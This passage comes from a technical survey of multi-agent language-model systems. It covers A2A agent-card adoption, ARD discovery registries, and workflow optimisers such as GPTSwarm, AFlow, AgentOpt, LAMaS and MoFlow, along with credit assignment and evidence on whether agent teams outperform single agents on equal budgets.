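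That figure is probably too low. A probe of `hotels.example` would miss a card on `agents.hotels.example`. The researchers also kept only cards with all eight required fields. That excluded many cards written for version 0.3, which had no `supportedInterfaces` field. A public search also can't find agents inside a company or a closed platform. For example, Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents in other apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation says more than 150 organisations back the protocol.

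Smaller searches aimed at companies with public APIs have found more cards per site. Kin Lane, who writes API Evangelist, checked 22,341 web hosts for the catalogue APIs.io. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026), published in July, reports that 65 providers had a card. Only 10 of those cards passed every check, 14 came close and 41 failed.

Several of Lane's checks came from the older format, so the results don't support the article's title. Lane marked cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 requires, and expected a web address and a protocol version at the top level of the card. The docs.rs notes for *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, a programming library for A2A, confirm that version 1.0 moved both into the `supportedInterfaces` entries. The hotel card shown earlier would have failed Lane's test even though it has every required field in the right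 place.

Lane also found genuine faults. Twelve providers gave their skills in the wrong format, and some gave their capabilities as a list, although both versions call for an object with named fields. Fifteen of the 65 still had the card at an address that A2A abandoned in July 2025, where current clients won't look.

APIs.io later corrected its grades. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) reports that 52 of 226 grades had been wrong, 46 of them too harsh. Of the 56 cards that still failed, 53 had no `protocolVersion`. Only 20 cards failed more than one check, so at least 33 failed solely because that field was missing. The article doesn't specify whether the check looks inside `supportedInterfaces`. If the check doesn't, some of those 33 cards may be correct.

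| Search | Cards found | Cards that passed | What the check covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| API providers, July 2026 | 65 | 10 | Several fields from the older format |
| API providers, September 2026 | 226 | 160 | Form of the capabilities and skills, and a protocol version |
| API providers, later count | 421 | 258 | Similar, but its explanation again treats `supportedInterfaces` as an error |
| 36.1 million registered domains | Valid cards only | 310 | All eight required fields |

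*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, the catalogue's current overview, gives the later count. The rise from 65 to 421 providers suggests that more companies are publishing cards, but the catalogue may also have added more companies to its list. An agent with a card doesn't always use A2A. Lane found that several of the ten passing cards led to MCP servers, including one for Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings. The servers' owners apparently used the cards because they wanted a standard place to describe a service.

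ARD has had even less uptake. About nine weeks after the draft, API Evangelist checked 37,751 reachable domains and found nine organisations with a catalogue file, among them Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. Four of the files passed ARD's own testing tool, but none fully met the specification. Of the eleven organisations that contributed to ARD, only two published a catalogue on any of the 127 domains checked. A trip planner that relied on ARD at the time would have had almost nothing to search, though these numbers may have grown since.

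### Matching a task to a skill

Even with a full registry, a client has to decide whether "Book a room" covers "somewhere to sleep near Penn Station". A2A doesn't define what any skill name means. Ghumare points out that a developer must therefore either have a model compare the task with the card or write a table that sends each kind of task to a particular agent.

If every hotel agent used the same label from a shared vocabulary, the planner could search for that exact label and ignore the wording of the descriptions. AGNTCY's records list skills under fixed names, but its own example gives a weather agent the skill `natural_language_processing/natural_language_understanding/contextual_comprehension`. A search for that label would find many agents that have nothing to do with weather, and nobody looking for a forecast would think to search for it. FIPA's shared ontologies had a similar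 weakness, since agents could request only what a vocabulary's designers had thought of.

ARD lets publishers choose their own labels, so if one lists `WeatherTool` and another lists `Forecast`, an exact search for either label would miss the other. Since August, entries have also been able to use terms from outside vocabularies and state which vocabulary each term comes from. Bu, Guha and Smith leave open which vocabularies registries should recognise.

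Searching by meaning avoids the need for identical labels. A registry can use a model to turn each sample query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same with the planner's request and compares the two lists. A common measure is cosine similarity,

similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖),

where **q** is the embedding of the request and **d** that of the sample query. The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Somewhere to sleep in New York" should therefore score well against "find a hotel room in Manhattan", although the two share almost no words. Bu and colleagues give the example of matching "foreign exchange" to "forex".

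This method is less suited to exact limits. "A room under $180" and "a room under $800" differ only in the number, so their embeddings are likely to be close. ARD's filters can handle such limits if the publisher has supplied a price field and the registry supports searching it. An entry must satisfy every filter in the request, but it can match any of the values listed within a filter. A planner could therefore accept agents in New York or New Jersey while requiring a particular type of interface.

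The sample queries that publishers supply also affect the results. For this trip, an agent listed with "book three nights in New York" will probably rank higher than one listed with "hospitality solutions for modern travellers", even if the second agent has better rooms.

### Is the description true?

A high relevance score means only that an agent's description fits the request, not that the agent can do the job. The descriptions are unverified, and ARD forbids clients from treating the score as a measure of trust or safety.

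A2A's optional signatures let a client confirm that the holder of a particular key signed a card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the card is accurate. The publisher puts the card into a standard layout, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and signs it with a private key. The client then fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. If the hotel company signed a card that lists New York and then closed its last New York hotel, the signature would remain valid and the planner would still send the traveller's request to the company's agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues likewise treat knowing who published a card and knowing whether its text is accurate as separate problems.

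Attestations provide evidence from outside the publisher. An ARD entry can link to documents such as a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls, and a client can search for entries that have one. The report helps a client decide who may receive the traveller's passport details, but it is no evidence that the agent finds cheap rooms. The search filter matches only what the entry lists, so someone still has to open the report and check that it covers this service.

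Automatic tests can keep part of a description up to date. APIs.io refetches every registered card each night and marks a registration as dead after three failures in a row. It would soon detect that the hotel company had taken its card down, but it doesn't test whether the company's agent can book a room.

To test the skill itself, somebody has to give the agent a task with a checkable result. For the hotel agent, a program could check for a booking reference, the right dates and a total of no more than $180, then confirm the reference with the hotel. Macaroon Network, a marketplace listed in the APIs.io catalogue, describes a similar system in which every service on sale has an acceptance test and the buyer's payment goes through only if the result passes. Such tests are easy to write for a booking but much harder for a request such as "find somewhere charming".

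An agent that has passed such a test may still have no room tonight, so the planner has to ask for a current offer, as a manager does in Contract Net.

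## What do the frameworks optimise, and what do they leave out?

Agent frameworks mostly run the prompts, models and routes that a developer gives them, while separate research tools search for better ones. The early tools, GPTSwarm and AFlow, optimised only for task score. Some tools from 2026 also account for cost and delay, but few account for whether a system succeeds every time or keeps working when an agent fails.

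### What the frameworks choose by themselves

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework run a workflow graph as the developer defined it. If the trip planner searches for flights and hotels one after the other, it will keep doing so even if a parallel search would save a lot of time. The model that picks the next agent in a group chat or a handoff doesn't compare the measured scores or costs of different routes either. Turn and token limits stop a run that gets too expensive, but they don't find a cheaper design.

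Logs and telemetry supply the numbers an optimiser needs. A developer can run the trip planner on 100 sample requests, count the acceptable itineraries, add up the tokens, change a prompt and repeat. The tools below automate this trial and error.

### Score, cost and delay

An optimiser needs an objective, the quantity it tries to raise or lower. For a multi-agent system, the problem is to choose the prompts *P*, the models *M* and the workflow graph *G* that maximise

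*J*(*P*, *M*, *G*) = E[score] − *a* · E[cost] − *b* · E[delay],

where E means the average over tasks, and the developer sets the weights *a* and *b*. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, use nearly the same formula for choosing models.

Suppose design A scores 0.82 and costs $0.40 a task, while design B scores 0.80 and costs $0.08. If we ignore delay and subtract 0.1 from the score for each dollar of cost, A comes to 0.82 − 0.040 = 0.780 and B to 0.80 − 0.008 = 0.792, so B ranks higher.

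A weight of 0.1 per dollar means that one more correct result is worth $10. Over 100 tasks, A gets two more correct results than B and costs $32 more, or $16 for each extra correct result. A developer who would pay more than $16 for a correct result should therefore choose A.

Costs add up across agents, but delays don't if agents work in parallel. Suppose the planner takes 5 seconds, the flight search 30, the hotel search 20 and the budget check 1. The times add up to 56 seconds, but the two searches run together, so the traveller waits only 5 + 30 + 1 = 36. In general,

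cost = sum of the costs of all steps,
delay = largest total time along any path through the graph.

The slowest path is called the critical path. Making the hotel search 15 seconds faster wouldn't shorten the wait, and making the flight search 15 seconds faster would shorten it by only 10, because the hotel search would then be the slower of the two. The formula assumes that each step starts as soon as its inputs are ready, but barriers between supersteps can add to the delay.

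### GPTSwarm and AFlow

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents a group of agents as a graph whose nodes are single operations, such as a model call or a web search. It searches for the best edges between agents and the best prompt for each node, with the task score as the only objective.

If there are *d* possible edges, there are up to 2ᵈ designs, which is already more than a million for 20 edges. GPTSwarm therefore gives each possible edge a probability and adjusts it by trial and error. In the crossword experiment described below, it worked like this:

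1. Every possible edge started with a probability of 10%.
2. The program drew 20 random graphs, including each edge with its current probability unless it would create a loop.
3. It ran each graph on a puzzle and scored the result.
4. It adjusted the probabilities to make high-scoring graphs more likely, then drew new graphs.

The adjustment uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If *θ* is the list of edge probabilities, *n* the number of graphs drawn, *u*(*G*ᵢ) the score of graph *i*, *p*(*G*ᵢ) the probability of drawing it and *α* the step size, the update is

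*θ* ← *θ* + (*α*/*n*) Σ *u*(*G*ᵢ) ∇ log *p*(*G*ᵢ).

On 20 small crosswords, ten rounds of this search raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 46.5% to 57.5%. But the researchers tested the graphs on the same 20 puzzles they had used for the search, so the gain may not extend to new ones. Random graphs with about the same number of edges scored 51.0%. The 6.5-point gap is about as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the choice of edges mattered.

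Improving the prompts had a clearer effect. On HumanEval's programming problems, adding worked examples to an agent's prompts raised accuracy from 76% to 88%. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which presents a competing tool, also found that better prompts contributed more than better graphs. In its tests, GPTSwarm's edge search mainly turned a fully connected graph into a sparser, more efficient one. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) criticises GPTSwarm for producing a single fixed graph, which can't adapt to different users and queries.

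Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, represent the workflow as code, which makes conditions and loops easier to express. They keep the model fixed and search over the prompts and the code that connects the model calls. The search builds a tree in which each workflow is an edited version of its parent:

1. AFlow picks one of the best workflows so far or the blank starting one. It favours high scores but sometimes picks at random.
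2. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, reads which earlier edits helped or hurt and makes a new one, such as adding a review step.
3. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on a set of validation problems and averages the scores.
4. It stores the result with the parent, so that later edits can take it into account.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores stop improving. With GPT-4o-mini, the resulting workflows averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and question answering. The best hand-designed method, which samples five answers and takes the most consistent one, averaged 76.0. The paper reports this 4.3-point difference as a relative improvement of 5.7%. The gain varied by benchmark. It was 9.8 points on the programming problems in MBPP and less than one point on GSM8K.

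The best workflow also depended on the model. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 with a workflow AFlow found using GPT-4o-mini, but 90.8 with one found using DeepSeek-V2.5. A developer who changes models may therefore need to search again. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search with the recommended settings. If the search led a developer to switch from design A to design B, the savings would cover the $44 after 138 tasks, but AFlow wouldn't choose design B because it maximises only the score.

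### AgentOpt: which model for which agent?

AgentOpt, released in April 2026, keeps the prompts and the graph fixed and searches for the best model for each role. With nine models and two roles there are 9² = 81 combinations. The four-agent trip planner would have 9⁴ = 6,561.

AgentOpt is a Python package that intercepts a program's requests to model providers and substitutes the model under test, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Hua and colleagues tested it on agents built in LangGraph. They compared several search methods, and the one they found best, UCB-E, repeatedly tests the combination with the highest value of

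average score so far + √(*c*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions the combination has answered and *c* sets how much to favour untested combinations. Suppose *c* is 0.25. A combination that averages 0.70 after 25 questions gets 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80, while one that averages 0.65 after four gets 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90. The second goes next, because four questions are too few to rule it out.

To check the search, Hua and colleagues also ran every combination on every question:

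| Benchmark | Combinations | Best models | Accuracy | Cost of testing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 81 | Ministral 3 8B as planner, Claude Opus 4.6 as solver | 74.3% | $51.90 |
| MathQA, mathematics | 81 | Claude Opus 4.6 as answerer, Claude Haiku 4.5 as critic | 98.8% | $123.87 |
| BFCL, calling functions | 9 | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Next 80B, tied | 70.0% | $84.80 |
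| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.8% | $4.71 |

UCB-E came close to these results after filling in a fifth of the table of combinations and questions. It averaged 73.5% on HotpotQA and 98.4% on MathQA, and it cut the cost of testing by 62% to 76% across the four benchmarks.

Opus was the strongest model in the test, yet using it as both planner and solver gave only 31.7% on HotpotQA. As planner, it often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. The fault may lie in the instructions rather than the model. In the MAFBench experiments, rewording an instruction made GPT-4o-mini call a tool it had ignored. AgentOpt doesn't search over wording, so it would miss a fix of this kind.

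The searches in these experiments also scored combinations by accuracy alone. The developer considers cost and delay only when comparing the results. This comparison can reveal large savings. On BFCL, Qwen3 Next matched Opus's accuracy at 1/32 of the cost, but a test with only 200 examples could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

### LAMaS: shortening the critical path

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) makes delay part of the search. For each question, a small network in its system, LAMaS, selects operations such as writing three answers in parallel, refining an answer or running code. Reinforcement learning trains the network to minimise a weighted sum of cost and delay while keeping average accuracy above a floor, set at the accuracy the same system reached without a delay penalty. If accuracy falls below the floor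 during training, the weight on accuracy rises automatically.

LAMaS also directs the delay penalty at the steps that cause the delay. Each operation's share of the penalty is

*w* = time of the slowest path through the operation / time of the critical path.

In the trip planner, the flight search is on the 36-second critical path, so its weight is 1. The slowest path through the hotel search takes 26 seconds, which gives it a weight of 0.72. Once LAMaS is running, a second small network can cancel the remaining operations, for example when the answers so far agree.

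The table compares LAMaS with MaAS, an earlier system that learns to balance accuracy against cost. Both used GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, MaAS | Accuracy, LAMaS | Delay, MaAS | Delay, LAMaS | Delay, LAMaS without the delay term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 93.7% | 48.1 s | 11.7 s | 15.8 s |
| HumanEval | 93.4% | 95.4% | 47.3 s | 21.0 s | 35.6 s |
| MATH | 52.7% | 53.3% | 109.9 s | 28.4 s | 35.3 s |
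| MMLU-Pro, professional knowledge | 65.4% | 66.3% | 49.1 s | 14.8 s | 22.5 s |

LAMaS cut delay by 56% to 76% relative to MaAS, and by 53% to 68% relative to the fastest of the three learned systems in the comparison. On three of the benchmarks, most of its speed advantage over MaAS didn't come from the delay term (last column). On GSM8K, LAMaS was already 32 seconds faster without the term, and adding it saved another 4 seconds.

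With two newer Qwen models, LAMaS was still about 60% faster than MaAS on HumanEval and 43% faster on MMLU-Pro. Shi and colleagues also added their method to two other systems, where it reduced delay by 27% to 39% with almost no change in accuracy.

### Removing messages, and random pruning

Some optimisers start with a working group of agents and remove links or whole agents to reduce communication. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these methods work better than removing links or agents at random. The study ran five of them, including GPTSwarm, on AutoGen's runtime with the same agents and prompts. In the main test, six agents worked for two rounds on four kinds of task, starting from five topologies.

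Across all the methods, optimised graphs lost an average of 0.77 percentage points of accuracy, while random pruning of the same size lost 0.44. The optimisers' average was worse because of one case. When the agents were in a chain, GPTSwarm removed a few links that every answer depended on, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 86 points. Without that case, the optimised graphs would have gained about 0.1 points. Still, four of the five methods beat random pruning on only two of the five topologies. The exception, DAGP, beat it on four and gained an average of 1.3 points.

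Sending fewer messages also didn't always reduce token use. AgentPrune removed links but added a final agent that read every agent's output. On GSM8K with a star topology, this added about 2,800 prompt tokens per question to the original 11,900, and accuracy fell slightly. An optimiser that counts only links would score this as an improvement. The experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may respond differently to pruning.

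### Training agents together

The optimisers above leave the language models unchanged, but reinforcement learning can change them. A team of agents attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. Developers can't do this through an ordinary API because it changes the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

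The main difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. If the flight agent finds a good fare but the hotel agent books the wrong weekend, the trip fails and both agents get a reward of zero. This makes the flight agent less likely to choose the good fare next time.

Over many trips such accidents should average out, because good fares appear in more successful trips than bad ones do. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that shared rewards push training in the right direction but are noisy, because each agent's update also reflects the other agents' luck. They also prove that rewarding only the agent whose answer the system selects is biased, because it trains agents to win the selection even if they displace a better answer.

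A contribution signal reduces noise by subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. If trips with the same request and hotel choice usually score 0.6, and this one scores 0.9, the flight agent's signal is 0.3. In a training run with nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found that agents learned faster with such a signal than with a shared reward, and that the signal worked at twice the learning rate.

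The Shapley value is another way to divide the credit. It averages how much an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose the trip scores 0.3 with only the flight agent, 0.1 with only the hotel agent, 0.8 with both and 0 with neither. The flight agent adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.5. The hotel agent adds 0.1 or 0.5, so its credit is 0.3, and the two credits sum to 0.8. Nine agents can form 2⁹ = 512 possible teams, so the method usually scores only a sample of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) rates this as the most principled approach it covers.

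Training can also become unstable if it compares every agent's reward with the same average. Suppose the planner usually scores 0.9 and the hotel agent 0.4, for a joint average of 0.65. A score of 0.7 would then count as good for the planner, although it is below its usual level, and 0.6 would count as bad for the hotel agent, although it is above its usual level. The remedy, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), is to compare each agent with its own record. The survey also covers methods in which a language model reads the agents' conversation and assigns the credit, or writes a program to assign it.

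Experiments on credit assignment are still small. *COSAC* (2026) trained four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on ten science questions. When the reward required the agents to agree on the correct answer, crediting each agent individually led to a final reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a standard method. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the standard method scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

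### Objectives that remain rare

Reliability is one thing the frameworks leave out. Suppose two trip planners both score 0.80. One handles the same 80 out of 100 requests correctly every time, and the other has an 80% chance of handling each request correctly. If each request runs three times, the first planner gets 80 requests right on all three runs, but the second gets only about 51. An optimiser that uses only average accuracy would rate the two planners equally.

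MoFlow (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) includes reliability in its search. It optimises accuracy, cost, delay, consistency across repeated runs and robustness to rewording of the question. The paper compares it with six earlier tools, of which four optimise a single quantity and two combine two quantities into one.

MoFlow searches without preset weights for the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on one objective without being worse on another. Designs A and B would both belong to it, but a design that scored 0.79 at $0.10 would not, because B scores higher and is cheaper. The developer can then choose weights and look up a suitable workflow without a new search. For software repairs, the options ranged from a single step that used 25,000 tokens to a four-step workflow with voting that used 194,000.

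On average, MoFlow covered an 11% to 13% wider range of good trade-offs than the best earlier tool, even though Lu and colleagues reran the earlier tools for each of the eleven sets of weights they tested. But they used only 20 to 50 test problems per benchmark. The search is also expensive. On one mathematics benchmark, running the candidate workflows took 132 million tokens. That would cost at least $1,320 at the Claude Fable 5.1 prices given earlier, although the researchers used a much cheaper model.

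Robustness to a failed agent is harder to optimise, because an optimiser may remove a backup agent that seems unnecessary in tests. Suppose the trip planner has two flight agents, and each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both are down at the same time only 0.25% of the time. If the optimiser tests the planner while both are working, the second agent adds cost without raising the score, so the optimiser removes it, and the planner then fails on 5% of trips.

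The closest experiment is in GPTSwarm, where Zhuge and colleagues added agents that deliberately gave wrong answers. The edge search filtered out their influence until the group did about as well as one honest agent. But those agents were harmful throughout the search, so the result doesn't show what happens when a useful agent fails later.

None of these tools has an objective for users whose interests differ. MoFlow could give a budget traveller and a business traveller different workflows, but that doesn't help if they are taking the trip together. Suppose one itinerary is worth 0.9 to the first traveller and 0.3 to the second, while another is worth 0.6 and 0.55. Maximising the total value selects the first itinerary (1.2 against 1.15), while maximising the less satisfied traveller's value selects the second (0.55 against 0.3). Someone has to choose one of these rules before an optimiser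 can apply it.

### The case for a simple objective

A developer might reasonably prefer to optimise accuracy alone, since each extra objective is another thing to get wrong. For example, MoFlow measures consistency by how little accuracy varies between runs, so a workflow that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. Delay is hard to measure because it depends on the provider, the hardware and the load, so Lu and colleagues count successive model calls instead of seconds.

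LAMaS also supports this view. When Shi and colleagues added a plain delay penalty, without the accuracy floor or the other safeguards, delay fell by only 2% to 11% compared with training without a penalty. Accuracy was 1.3 to 5.3 points lower than with the full system.

However, leaving cost out of the objective gives it a weight of zero. Design A would then rank above design B even if A cost $400 a task. Setting a minimum accuracy avoids this without requiring the developer to put a price on a correct answer. A developer who picks the cheapest design that scores at least 0.80 would choose B.

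Accuracy can also be harder to measure than cost. A few dozen runs would probably show that B is cheaper than A. To show that A is more accurate by twice the standard error, the developer would need to run each design on about 3,000 separate tasks, at a total cost of nearly $1,500.

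## When do several agents do better than one on the same budget?

Several agents are most likely to beat one when they can work on separate parts of a task or when they hold different information. When all the agents read the same question, a majority vote among independent answers from one model usually scores about as well as the team and uses fewer tokens. Many published gains come from comparing a team with a single run of one agent, which had a much smaller budget.

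### Computation and coordination

Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. They make ten model calls, so they may well beat an agent that makes one call, even if they learn nothing from each other. To find out what the discussion adds, a researcher can compare the team with a majority vote, in which one model answers several times independently and a program takes the commonest answer. The team's apparent gain then splits into two parts:

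team − single run = (vote − single run) + (team − vote).

The first part comes from extra computation and the second from coordination. In PACE, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that a team must beat a baseline that used at least as many resources to show that coordination helps, while a baseline that did at least as well with no more resources is enough to rule out a benefit.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran debates among five copies of a model, using two small open models and seven benchmarks. Averaged over the 14 combinations, the results were:

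| Method | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 67.0% | – |
| Majority vote among five answers | 74.7% | +7.6 points, from computation |
| Debate among five agents, two rounds | 71.5% | −3.1 points, from coordination |

The debate scored lower than the vote, although it seems to add 4.5 points compared with a single run. The vote used the five agents' first answers, from before they had read each other's, so the debate included all of the vote's computation and more.

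Results varied by benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 99% on simple arithmetic, compared with 76% for the debate, and the vote also led on school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, the debate tied or led by up to 2.7 points.

Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a model of how agents change their minds. For example, an agent's belief might consist of ten counters, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers from similar agents and adds a counter for each. On average three of the five are right, so nine of its 15 counters are now for the right answer, which is still 60%. Discussion can move a particular group in either direction, but it doesn't raise average accuracy. Majority voting raises accuracy to 68% when five agents choose between two answers and each has an independent 60% chance of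 being right.

The agents in this model only count answers, whereas a real agent may recognise a good argument. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version allows for that, and it shows that discussion can help a weak group but harm a strong one. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. After one round, a group that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. With more rounds, both move towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%.

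### The PACE audit

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies compared the same teams of agents with both a single run and repeated sampling, in 318 pairs of comparisons. The teams beat the single run in only 123 pairs, and in 53 of those, the lead vanished or reversed against repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 leads had been clearly larger than chance would explain to begin with.

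The teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget, and failed to outscore them in 74% of comparisons. The nine studies aren't a random sample. Six are sceptical audits, and one of them supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit of these nine studies is good evidence that weak baselines make teams look better than they are, but it can't establish how often coordination helps in general.

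One study in the audit, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that teams did better than voting on equal computing budgets. Debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which a model reads several agents' answers and writes a new one, beat it by 2.7 points. The teams kept improving after voting had levelled off, especially on harder tasks.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, however, debate scored slightly below voting. The five debating copies of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier correctly answered 56.7% of 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks in the favourable study. A vote among 16 samples got 58.1% right with 29% fewer tokens. The uncertainty is wide enough that debate could still have a true advantage of 3.5 points. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting on the same budget.

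In a control condition, the agents received messages about a different question and still scored 55.0%, so the content of the real messages added little. Debate also made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five did so on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. The main experiment used one small model with no separate thinking mode, so the results may not hold for current leading models.

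### Equal thinking tokens

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can cap the number of these thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same cap. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy for some of their designs:

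| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Specialised roles | Debate | Independent answers, then a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for either the single agent or the teams to reason usefully. At every budget of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. But its lead over the better teams had shrunk to less than a point by 10,000 tokens, so "outperform" in the title is too strong for large budgets.

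The models could stop thinking before they reached the cap. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much visible reasoning alone as in a sequential team. Stopping early sometimes hurt the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, debate beat the single agent by an average of 3.8 points at budgets of 500 tokens or more. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, the lead fell to 1.6 points. Developers can try a similar prompt before adding a second agent.

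Tran and Kiela didn't count the tokens that agents read in prompts and messages, which favours the teams. They also gave the agents no tools.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) frames the choice as one between making a single agent stronger and running more agents. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an agent's advantage over guessing grows as its computing budget raised to the power *β*. If *n* agents split the budget equally, each one's advantage shrinks by a factor of *n*^*β*. A majority vote multiplies small, independent advantages by roughly √*n*, so the combined effect is about

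*n*^(1/2 − *β*).

Splitting the budget helps only if *β* is below one half, meaning that the returns from extra thinking diminish quickly. This fits the table, where the single agent gained less than a point between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, while the independent agents with a judge gained almost nine. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, which makes a vote less useful.

### Which tasks suit a team?

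Answering a question is different from a job that takes many actions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested six kinds of job with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
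- In a decentralised team, all the agents talk to one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

All the systems had the same tools, task prompts and limit on total iterations. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
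| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2.1% | −14.9% |
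| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combines their findings. But crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three dependent steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. In a centralised team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because a lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

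Although iterations were equal, Kim and colleagues put the teams' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's, so some of the gain in financial analysis may come from the extra computation. But extra tokens alone can't explain the pattern, because the teams still did worse than the single agent in Minecraft.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of test configurations on software repair and command-line tasks. They call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The office tasks are a partial exception, because the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already succeeded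 62.9% of the time. A model's success rate also rises with each new version, so a team that helps now may become unnecessary within a year.

The trip planner serves a traveller, who may need to answer questions along the way. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers have so far derived scaling principles from settings without a user. It places the burden of proof on the multi-agent design when a user is involved.

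### Gains that may be noise

Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration for software repair and command-line work, so the small differences in those results could easily be chance. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured how large such chance differences can be. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks with three set-ups: one without shared notes, and two that gave agents notes about earlier failures in different ways. No notes existed on the first attempt, so the set-ups should have performed alike.

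Several agents did not do better than one in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's test. The largest gap between two set-ups was 18 points in the first run and looked statistically significant, but when the whole test was repeated, the same gap was 3 points in the other direction. The cleanest comparison was between two set-ups that sent equivalent requests, and their gap was 10 points in the first run and zero in the repeat. In the first run, all three set-ups succeeded on 54% of tasks on the second attempt, when notes about failures were available.

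Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then listed ten published gains from coordination. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of the uncertainty range for their cleanest comparison. One of the seven was AutoGen's gain of about 6 points in mathematics. These gains may still be real, because the 12-point limit comes from one model and one set of tasks, and a test with thousands of problems has much less noise than one with 100. In a smaller test on airline tasks, the gaps between equivalent set-ups were close to zero.

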